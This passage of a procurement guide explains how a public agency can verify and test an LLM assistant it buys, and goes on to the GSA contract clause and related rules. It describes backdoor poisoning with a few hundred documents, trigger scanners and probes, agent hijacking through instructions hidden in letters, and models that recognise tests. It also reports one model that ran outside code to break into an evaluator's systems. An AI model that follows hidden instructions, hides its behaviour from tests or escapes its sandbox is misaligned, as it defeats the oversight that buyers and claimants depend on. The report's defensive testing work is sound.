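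Hardware attestation shows the buyer which weights and software are running, without revealing the weights. The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. The attestation covers only requests that reach the protected environment, so the buyer's encrypted connection has to end inside it. Like a matching hash on a downloaded file, attestation doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors.

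Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from protection on one NVIDIA H100 chip running Llama 3 8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, as a busy service might handle, protection reduced total output by 3% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15%.

A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The provider commits to a set of weights and sends a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, about a thousandth of the size of a 70-billion-weight language model. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the overhead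 for large language models as substantial.

Attestation is therefore the more realistic of the two to ask for in 2026. NVIDIA supports it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, but the host has to offer it, and the buyer needs software it can inspect and a reliable source for the expected hashes. Cai and colleagues think the main barrier is getting providers to adopt it. A public body should ask bidders about attestation before award, while it can still choose a host that offers it.

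### The benefits agency's test

The agency's reference has to be the integrator's fine-tuned model. If the agency compared the live service with the March release, the test would detect the fine-tuning and reveal nothing about the reseller. The agency should ask the integrator for a copy of the weights, or supervised access to one, along with the assistant's instructions and settings.

The agency could then run the rank test with 100 realistic letters that contain no real claimants' details. It would send each letter to the live service once, during normal working hours, and run it 100 times on the reference. If the test raised a flag, the agency would ask the reseller how it had quantized the model and which software it used, then repeat the test with the reference set up the same way. A second flag would justify an inspection of the servers.

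If the integrator refuses to share the weights, it could run the model under supervision before launch and let the agency record several answers to each letter. The agency could then use the MMD test, which needs only these answers and not the model itself, as the rank test does. However, the agency would have to send each letter to the live service several times, which would make the audit easier for the reseller to recognise.

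## Testing for hidden behaviour and weak defences

The assistant could pass all of the benefits agency's checks and still mislead a caseworker or leak a claimant's records. The checks confirm that the base model is genuine, that the integrator built on it as declared, and that the reseller serves the right weights, but they do not cover how the model behaves when it reads a particular letter.

A model may contain a backdoor that someone planted by tampering with the training data or the weights. It may also have picked up an unintended bias in training, or be poor at resisting malicious instructions, which matters to an agency that accepts letters from anyone. These risks need different tests. Ordinary test letters are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, but a bias appears whenever the relevant subject comes up. A tester can measure resistance to malicious instructions by attacking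 the model.

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means adding documents to that data to change the model's behaviour. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute report that the number of documents needed hardly changes with the size of the model (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

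Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but leave its other output normal. The backdoor worked at all four sizes with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

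Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and the model still refused when the trigger was missing.

The integrator fine-tuned its model on 20,000 letters from another agency, and anyone who handled those letters could have altered some of them. If 250 were poisoned, a random sample of 240 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, but the person reading the sample would still have to recognise it. Asking who had access to the letters takes less work than reading a sample and is probably more useful.

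The study's finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor may not extend to other behaviours or larger models. In the pretraining experiments, the models learned only to write gibberish or switch from English to German, and the largest had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers also placed the documents in the data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. The integrator's fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor in the base model, but the agency can't rely on it.

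### Scanning a model for backdoors

In 2026 Microsoft researchers presented Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised poisoned training examples and looks for fragments that recur in them. It then ranks the fragments by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences later ones.

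The scanner doesn't have to retrain the model, but it needs the weights to read the attention values. The benefits agency can therefore scan the March release itself. It can scan the fine-tuned model only with the integrator's help, and a customer of a closed model can't run the scanner at all.

One test used six models with a planted trigger that made them write insecure code. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them. Six models are too few to establish a detection rate, since even five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

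Backdoors are presumably rare, so most flags could well be false alarms. This scanner produces a candidate trigger, which staff can enter to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This makes false alarms fairly easy to dismiss, so missed backdoors are the bigger worry.

The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, such as a particular phrase, and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated it.

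The same researchers' own method compares the suspect model with a fine-tuned counterpart. It ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an analyst would still have had to recognise the question as the clue.

Other detectors start with a behaviour and search for text that triggers it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a search for a short text that makes a model give the same output to many harmless prompts. The detection score is the share of prompts for which the text produces that output. This search is poorly suited to a backdoor that makes each summary slightly worse in a different way. The programme also studied backdoors that activate only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message.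 A tester who leaves out the integrator's system prompt could miss such a backdoor.

Another approach is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state as it runs for signs that the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agency that processes 50,000 letters a month would have 500 false alerts to investigate. The signal might also disappear in another family of models, or if an attacker trained the backdoor to evade the probe.

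*LLM Forensics* (2026) tested models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switched the language. Patterns in the models' internal state separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The patterns that reveal a trigger also don't necessarily control the behaviour, so an auditor who finds a backdoor in the weights may not be able to disable it.

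### Bias absorbed in training

In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The testers gave the model a plain programming task, then the same task with extra details, such as who would use the program or where. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that they used 50 tasks in 121 wordings and ran each five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. CrowdStrike scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

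CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* found that a DeepSeek model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when prompts contained no sensitive words. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the rate was 27.2% when the task mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of eight percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The "50%" in the headline is the largest relative increase. The model also refused 45% of requests related to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, although its written reasoning contained plans for a valid answer.

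Each wording was tested only 250 times. If the baseline was also tested 250 times, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and with 120 other wordings to compare, a few such gaps are likely by chance alone. The evidence for a real effect is therefore the pattern across several sensitive subjects. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, accepts that pattern, as does VentureBeat, which sees it as a sign of how far DeepSeek's developers went to suppress such topics.

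CrowdStrike's figures don't show that anyone meant to weaken the code. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could make its work on them worse as a side effect. The cause makes little difference to a buyer's risk, but it would matter a great deal in an accusation of sabotage.

Bias can also depend on the language of the request. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the bias. The benefits agency should test its assistant in every language its claimants write in.

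### How easily outsiders can take over a model

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or change a record. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. Hijacking is the greater danger for the benefits agency, because the assistant reads letters written by claimants but takes requests only from the agency's own caseworkers.

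CAISI has published the best-known government comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that, in one task, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

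CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a model from another Chinese developer, describes the hijacking test in more detail. The agent worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid instructions in each of these, with four malicious goals. Before the real test, they used a separate set of cases to choose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. An automated system then developed new attacks tailored to each model.

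| Model | CAISI published | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions | Answered 94% under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Never hijacked by the public attacks | Refused most malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks to develop working attacks |
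| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No result | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks |

The Kimi K3 entry comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested only hacking ability. The evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2 Thinking also cover capability at length. For instance, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models, but that doesn't help a buyer judge whether a malicious letter could take over the model.

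GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. It also resisted the tailored attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the comparison, though not for as long as the closed US models. A result for one Chinese model therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, or even for the same developer's next release. This matters when such tests are used to justify a ban on a whole country's models.

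In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI reached the closed US models through cloud services, with the developers' filters switched on for the security tests. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, because that is how they would run if a buyer simply downloaded them. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between a filtered cloud service and a downloaded model. But it can't show how much of the gap between them comes from the models themselves, and an integrator could add filters to an open-weight model. CAISI acknowledges that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

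The evaluation's framing is also political. In the DeepSeek press release, the US commerce secretary said it showed that "American AI dominates". The evaluation compared American models only with Chinese ones, so it offers no guidance to a public body considering a French or Canadian model. The hijacking test is private, which prevents outsiders from repeating it but also stops developers from training their models to pass. These problems don't explain a difference as large as 94% against 8%, but the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

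Tests run by a developer's competitors call for more caution. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models.

NIST has since renamed CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists possible backdoors in foreign systems among the subjects the centre is to assess. The evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 measured weak defences and censorship but aren't evidence that any of these models contains a backdoor.

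### What a clean test can show

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials, the limit p is about 0.1%, so an agency that processes 50,000 letters a month could have up to about 50 failures a month. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials.

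The calculation holds only for inputs like those in the test. If a trigger appears in one letter in a million, a random sample of 3,000 letters has a 0.3% chance of including it, so the model could misbehave every time the trigger appears and still pass.

Trials also have to be independent. Running 30 letters 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but these cover only 30 letters. CrowdStrike's 30,250 tests similarly used 50 programming tasks.

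Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If each malicious letter had a 0.1% chance of success, someone who sent 1,000 different ones would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learned from each failure would need fewer. A model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one, so CAISI recommends adaptive testing, in which testers keep developing new attacks against the specific system they are testing.

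Models often recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December 2026 UK AISI reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, points out that a model capable of deception could behave well when it recognises a test and differently in use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model recognises the test, although recognition doesn't prove that it behaves differently.

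Some models also cheat in tests. During a hacking evaluation that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. UK AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. A tester should therefore read a sample of the records behind a good score and keep the test environment isolated from important systems.

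These examples come mostly from the leading models, and a smaller open-weight model may be less likely to notice a test. Realistic test material is still worth using because it costs little extra. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents.

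### A test plan for the benefits agency

The right amount of testing depends on what the assistant can access. Suppose it can use the agency's case system to open a claimant's case file and save a draft reply. The AI-BOM listed only letters going out and summaries and drafts coming back, so the integrator first has to correct the data-flow entry.

Before testing anything, the agency should remove access that the assistant doesn't need. The case system should let the assistant open only the file of the claimant whose letter the caseworker is reading. The assistant shouldn't be able to send mail, visit web addresses or change a payment. The case system has to enforce these limits because a hijacked model can ignore instructions in its prompt. With these limits, a successful attack could still distort a summary or a draft, but it couldn't pull data from thousands of files.

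Hijacking deserves the most effort. The agency can copy CAISI's design in a duplicate of the case system filled with invented claimants. Hidden instructions could go in three places: the letter, the scanned medical certificate and the older notes in the case file. The testers would try for four results:

- a summary that overstates the medical evidence;
- another claimant's details in a draft;
- a false link or bank account number in a reply;
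- an unwanted change to the file.

With 250 different letters for each of the 12 combinations, the agency would have 3,000 trials. If no attack succeeded, the overall success rate of attacks like these would be below about 0.1%, but the upper limit for any single combination would be a higher 1.2%. The agency should therefore look at each combination separately, especially the one that exposes another claimant's details.

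One or two skilled testers should then spend several days inventing attacks tailored to this assistant. They can begin with attacks that have beaten strong models. CAISI found in a large red-teaming competition that such attacks tend to work on weaker models too, while attacks that beat weak models often fail on strong ones.

| Other test | Size | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary letters | 300 letters checked by caseworkers | Serious errors in fewer than about 1% of letters |
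| Bias: the same letter with one detail changed, such as nationality or language | About 400 letters in each version | Small differences, and details nobody thought to change |
| Backdoor scan of the base model and, with the integrator's help, the fine-tuned one | One scan of each | Triggers that vary or depend on the subject |
| Harmful requests from caseworkers | A few dozen | Rare or cleverly worded misuse |

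At three minutes a letter, checking 300 summaries takes about 15 hours of staff time, and checking 3,000 would take 150. Checking 300 seems enough as long as caseworkers read every draft alongside the original letter. Software can check a larger batch for obvious faults, such as a name that doesn't appear in the case file. For the bias test, 400 letters in each version would give the agency about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

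All the tests except the scan should go through the API that caseworkers will use, with the integrator's system prompt and filters in place. The test letters should look like real ones, with the usual spelling mistakes and poorly scanned pages, and shouldn't contain names like "Test Claimant" that would reveal they are tests.

If an attack gets another claimant's details into a draft, the agency should keep the assistant away from the case system until the integrator has fixed the fault and the testers have repeated the attack. Until then, caseworkers could still use it to summarise one letter at a time. A distorted summary is less serious if the caseworker can see the original letter, but the agency would have to repeat the hijacking tests before letting the assistant send replies on its own.

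## Writing the requirements into the contract

The benefits agency can't do most of this testing alone. It needs the integrator's weights and training logs, permission to attack the live service, and access to the reseller's servers if a test raises a second flag. A supplier has less reason to agree to any of this once it has won the contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, couldn't require tests of its planning tool after the contract was awarded.

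GSA has put many such duties into GSAR 552.239-7001, a standard clause in its procurement regulation for buying large language models (LLMs). GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. Two earlier drafts, from March and June, show which duties suppliers resisted and where GSA gave way.

### The clause's legal status

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets its staff use new contract terms before the agency finishes formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains how such deviations work. Contracting officers must use the new text in solicitations issued on or after the effective date, and they may add it to an existing contract if the contractor gets something in return. The text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

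A company therefore has these duties only if the clause is in its contract. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause in a 6 November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies buy from. The wording could still change, because the formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

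### When it applies

The clause applies if an LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. The June draft applied whenever an LLM processed government data, which Mondaq (2026) points out could have covered contractors whose own systems handled such data only incidentally. The final clause drops out of the contract if the contractor uses the LLM only for its internal work, or if the AI is incidental to the product.

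Agencies and suppliers will probably argue about what counts as "incidental". The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) warned that the limits of its exceptions were unclear. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which the LLM is a material feature, so an office assistant that an agency pays extra for would probably be covered. The chatbot that a vendor added to GSA's building-maintenance program probably wouldn't be, even though staff could type government data into it. An agency can address such cases by requiring vendors to get its approval before turning on any AI feature.

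The clause also excludes internal use, so it wouldn't apply if a contractor that processes claims by hand had its staff summarise letters with a chatbot. Other terms on safeguarding government information would still apply, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), so an agency should make sure those terms cover the contractor's own AI tools.

### From a ban on foreign components to a preference

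| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI of every kind | LLMs that process government data | LLMs that are a material feature and directly receive or produce government data |
| Foreign components | Banned | Ban removed | Preference for US-run systems |
| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate duties for four roles | Duties pass to firms that handle government data while doing specified AI work |
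| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents government contractors, objected that even American companies use overseas developers, foreign training data and open-source components written by international communities. Compliance would also have been almost impossible to check, since no test can establish the nationality of everyone who contributed data or code.

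GSA dropped the ban in June and divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The main contractor had to pass on a separate clause for each role, an arrangement known as flow-down. But some companies in these roles had no contract with anyone in the chain. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

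### The developer who signs no contract

An integrator that downloads a free model without a contract with its developer can't pass contractual duties on to that developer, which may never learn that a government is using the model. Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and GSA largely adopted this principle.

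Under the final clause, the contractor must pass on duties to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. The definition of a subcontractor includes only firms that both supply goods or services in connection with the contract and handle that data, as the reseller hosting the benefits agency's assistant does. A developer that only publishes its weights does neither, so it seems to have no duties under the clause.

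GSA treats the provisions on origin, ownership and foreign control differently. The contractor doesn't have to pass these on for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. An integrator that builds on an open-weight model may therefore owe the government assurances about its origin that the developer has no duty to support. The integrator can document its own checks, such as the download record, the developer's signature and whatever the model card discloses about training. The clause requires only "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors, which should help an integrator that has documented these checks, but GSA could usefully confirm that such records are enough.

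The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can examine how a developer trained a fully open model but mostly have to trust the developer's account of an open-weight one. But publishing the data doesn't make a model safe. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a reviewer could easily miss that many in a public dataset of billions. Few leading models are fully open, so the exception will also help fewer suppliers than its name suggests.

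The final clause still mentions the four roles from June but no longer defines them, and Mondaq found it unclear whether GSA would issue new companion clauses. A contract that names each company and lists its duties avoids relying on the undefined roles.

### US-run systems and changes made for foreign governments

Contractors must "maximize" their use of LLM systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign government control, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This is a preference with no numerical target, so the contracting officer would have to decide whether a bidder had done enough. For example, a Chinese open-weight model run on American servers would meet the part about operation but not the part about development. Laws and orders that exclude particular suppliers apply separately.

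The contractor must also investigate and disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the LLM at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. This disclosure is more useful to a buyer concerned about provenance than the developer's nationality alone. It might help explain, for example, CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated more party positions in Chinese than in English.

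On its face, however, the duty also covers an American model that its developer adjusted to comply with EU law. Vendors of many harmless products will therefore have to answer "yes", and the agency should then ask what changed. An integrator that didn't train the model may not know the answer. In that case, the agency should record what is unknown and ask what the integrator did to find out.

### The right to test and to stop

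Under the final clause, the government may run its own automated tests of the LLM. Will reports that these can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses, which is broad enough to include hijacking tests and checks for model substitution. But a right to run automated tests gives the agency black-box access. It doesn't obviously entitle an auditor to compare weights, read training logs or inspect a host's servers, so an agency that wants those rights has to add them to the contract.

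The March draft had more detailed terms that a buyer could copy. It let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", at any time and with its own questions. The contractor had to supply the interfaces for automated testing, and the government didn't have to reveal its test data. These terms make it harder for a supplier to prepare a special version for the test or to train the model on the questions.

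The March draft also required a summary of "model routing decisions", meaning which model the system chose for each request and why. This would help an agency that suspects a host of sending some requests to a cheaper model, although an untruthful host could falsify the record. The final clause requires a summary of the system's recorded steps, available through an API and an audit trail. A buyer should specify that these steps include the name and version of the model that answered.

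The final clause mostly replaces the detailed "unbiased AI principles" in both drafts with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", which Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean different things to different people. The same criticism applies to any test that doesn't define failure. Suppliers can't know in advance what an official will consider ideological, whereas they can prepare for a test that sets a limit on successful hijackings.

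The final clause strengthened the right to suspend, since the government no longer needs to point to an unresolved problem. This is sensible when a fault might expose personal data, because an agency shouldn't have to prove a breach before it disconnects the system. GSA also capped contractors' removal costs. If it terminates a $2 million order for cause, the contractor pays at most $500,000 towards removing the system. The June draft added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Any buyer could reasonably offer this for a late document, as long as it can suspend the service in the meantime.

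### Notice of changes and incidents

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| The model's provider decides to retire it | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| A change materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
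| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actually knowing about it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

Thirty days' notice of a new model gives an agency time to repeat its main tests, if it has access to the model during that period. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that private buyers should copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the new model and a right to test it. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep both versions available for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. In the final clause, a contractor whose provider is retiring a model must use best efforts to give the government access to the replacement. This is weaker than a guaranteed test period, but an integrator can't keep a closed model running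 after the developer switches it off.

Quantizing a model more heavily doesn't clearly count as adding or replacing an LLM, so the host might owe notice only if the change made the answers materially worse, and then only afterward. The rank test had little power to detect 8-bit copies, so the agency might never find out on its own. A contract should therefore list the changes that need advance notice, including changes to numerical precision, hosting company and system prompt.

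The deadline for violations starts when the contractor has "actual knowledge" of them, which gives it some incentive not to look for them. The duty to vet and oversee subcontractors counters that incentive, and an agency can strengthen that duty by setting dates for the contractor's own checks.

After June, GSA narrowed the duty to report incidents. The earlier draft covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data, while the final clause covers incidents that affect the LLM and may affect the data. Reports that a supplier already files under FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, can count if they contain the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time. This avoids duplicate paperwork with little loss of security. But a newly published flaw in the base model isn't necessarily an incident, so an agency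 should also require the integrator to report any flaw it learns of in a component listed in the AI-BOM.

### Data, deletion and exit

Contractors must keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, meaning that software controls keep the two apart even on shared machines. They generally have to keep the data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-approved services, and can't train models on it unless the contract expressly allows that. Hosting and support companies may see the data only as needed for the contract. Because usage records can also be sensitive, the clause defines "government usage context" as records that reveal how the government works or what it is working on, even if they don't include the text of any request.

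During the contract, the supplier must support exporting government data in open or standard formats. When it ends, the supplier must permanently delete the data and anything custom-built for the government, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes, caches and backups. Legal 500 advises contractors to plan for this before award, because waiting until the end can make it costly or technically impracticable.

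An agency can't verify deletion by testing, since it can't search every backup a host might have. Instead it gets a signed record, which at least establishes who is responsible if the data later turns up. Deletion can also destroy evidence. If the agency is still investigating whether the host served the right model, it needs the fine-tuned weights and the logs. The contracting officer can order the contractor to keep them, but must do so in writing before they are deleted. The clause requires contractors to preserve evidence for 90 days for security incidents, but a suspected model substitution may not count as one.

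### Overriding the supplier's standard terms

The clause overrides any conflicting commercial terms, such as an online agreement that a user accepts with a click. Suppliers objected because they had expected to sell to the government largely on their usual terms. GSA added that the clause supplements the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, but left the override in place.

GSA was right to keep the override of suppliers' standard terms. Those terms may let a supplier change models without notice or prohibit customers from probing its security, either of which would undermine the right to test. But the override only governs the contract with the government. If the integrator's agreement with its host allows the host to swap models freely, the integrator has to renegotiate that agreement or accept the risk of breaching the GSA clause. Legal 500 warns that contractors can be responsible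 for a third-party model they don't control.

### What other rules require

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for federal agencies' AI purchases. Its memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, directs agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on one vendor, and secure the right to monitor and test systems after award. It also bars vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, implements the executive order on "unbiased" AI. It requires agencies buying an LLM to obtain basic documentation, such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. Agencies can also ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model and whether another company modified it. Both memoranda bind agencies, and their requirements apply to suppliers through contracts.

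The EU AI Act legally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it technical information, including the type and origin of the training data where applicable. An integrator in the EU can rely on this duty to fill in some of the AI-BOM entries that would otherwise be "unknown". A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk". It must still publish a summary of the training content. This exemption can therefore cover open-weight models whose training data is secret, whereas GSA's exception covers only fully open models.

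The Act also sets documentation, logging and security requirements for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The benefits agency's assistant only summarises letters and drafts replies, so it might fall outside this category, though this is less clear if its summaries influence caseworkers' decisions. Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. A buyer that wants the documents at award should ask for them in the contract, whenever the legal requirements take effect.

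The EU model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns the AI Act's requirements into duties the supplier owes directly to the buyer and includes a right to audit the supplier. The clauses don't cover payment, liability or intellectual property, so a buyer has to attach them to a main contract.

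Britain relies mainly on guidance. Procurement Policy Note 017 gives central government buyers sample questions to put to bidders about their use of AI. The voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is more helpful for drafting technical requirements. It recommends that developers document their data and models, publish hashes of the components they release, and test for security before release. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes optional model clauses on suppliers' use of AI, records of that use, and protection of the buyer's data. Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government sets mandatory rules for how most national agencies manage AI, but it creates no duties for suppliers.

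| Instrument | Whom it binds | Provenance | Security testing and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Contractors whose contracts include it | Preference for US-run systems; disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | Government may run automated tests |
| OMB M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Preference for American AI | Agencies must secure rights to test and monitor |
| OMB M-26-04 | US federal agencies buying LLMs | Model cards; optionally, training and modification details | Concerns bias and accuracy more than security |
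| EU AI Act | Developers, suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Technical information for companies that build on a model | Security duties for high-risk systems and the riskiest models; regulators inspect |
| EU model clauses | Parties that adopt them | Technical documentation for the buyer | Buyer may audit the supplier |
| UK code of practice | Nobody, unless a contract cites it | Records of data and models; hashes | Security tests before release |
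| Australian model clauses | Parties that adopt them | Disclosure and records of AI use | Depends on the clauses chosen |

The benefits agency would need to draw on more than one of these texts. The GSA clause has the clearest deadlines, the EU model clauses have a broader audit right, and the UK code covers the hashes the agency needs to identify a file. Copying one requirement from each is easier than negotiating new wording, and voluntary terms become binding once both sides sign them.

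### Small suppliers and small buyers

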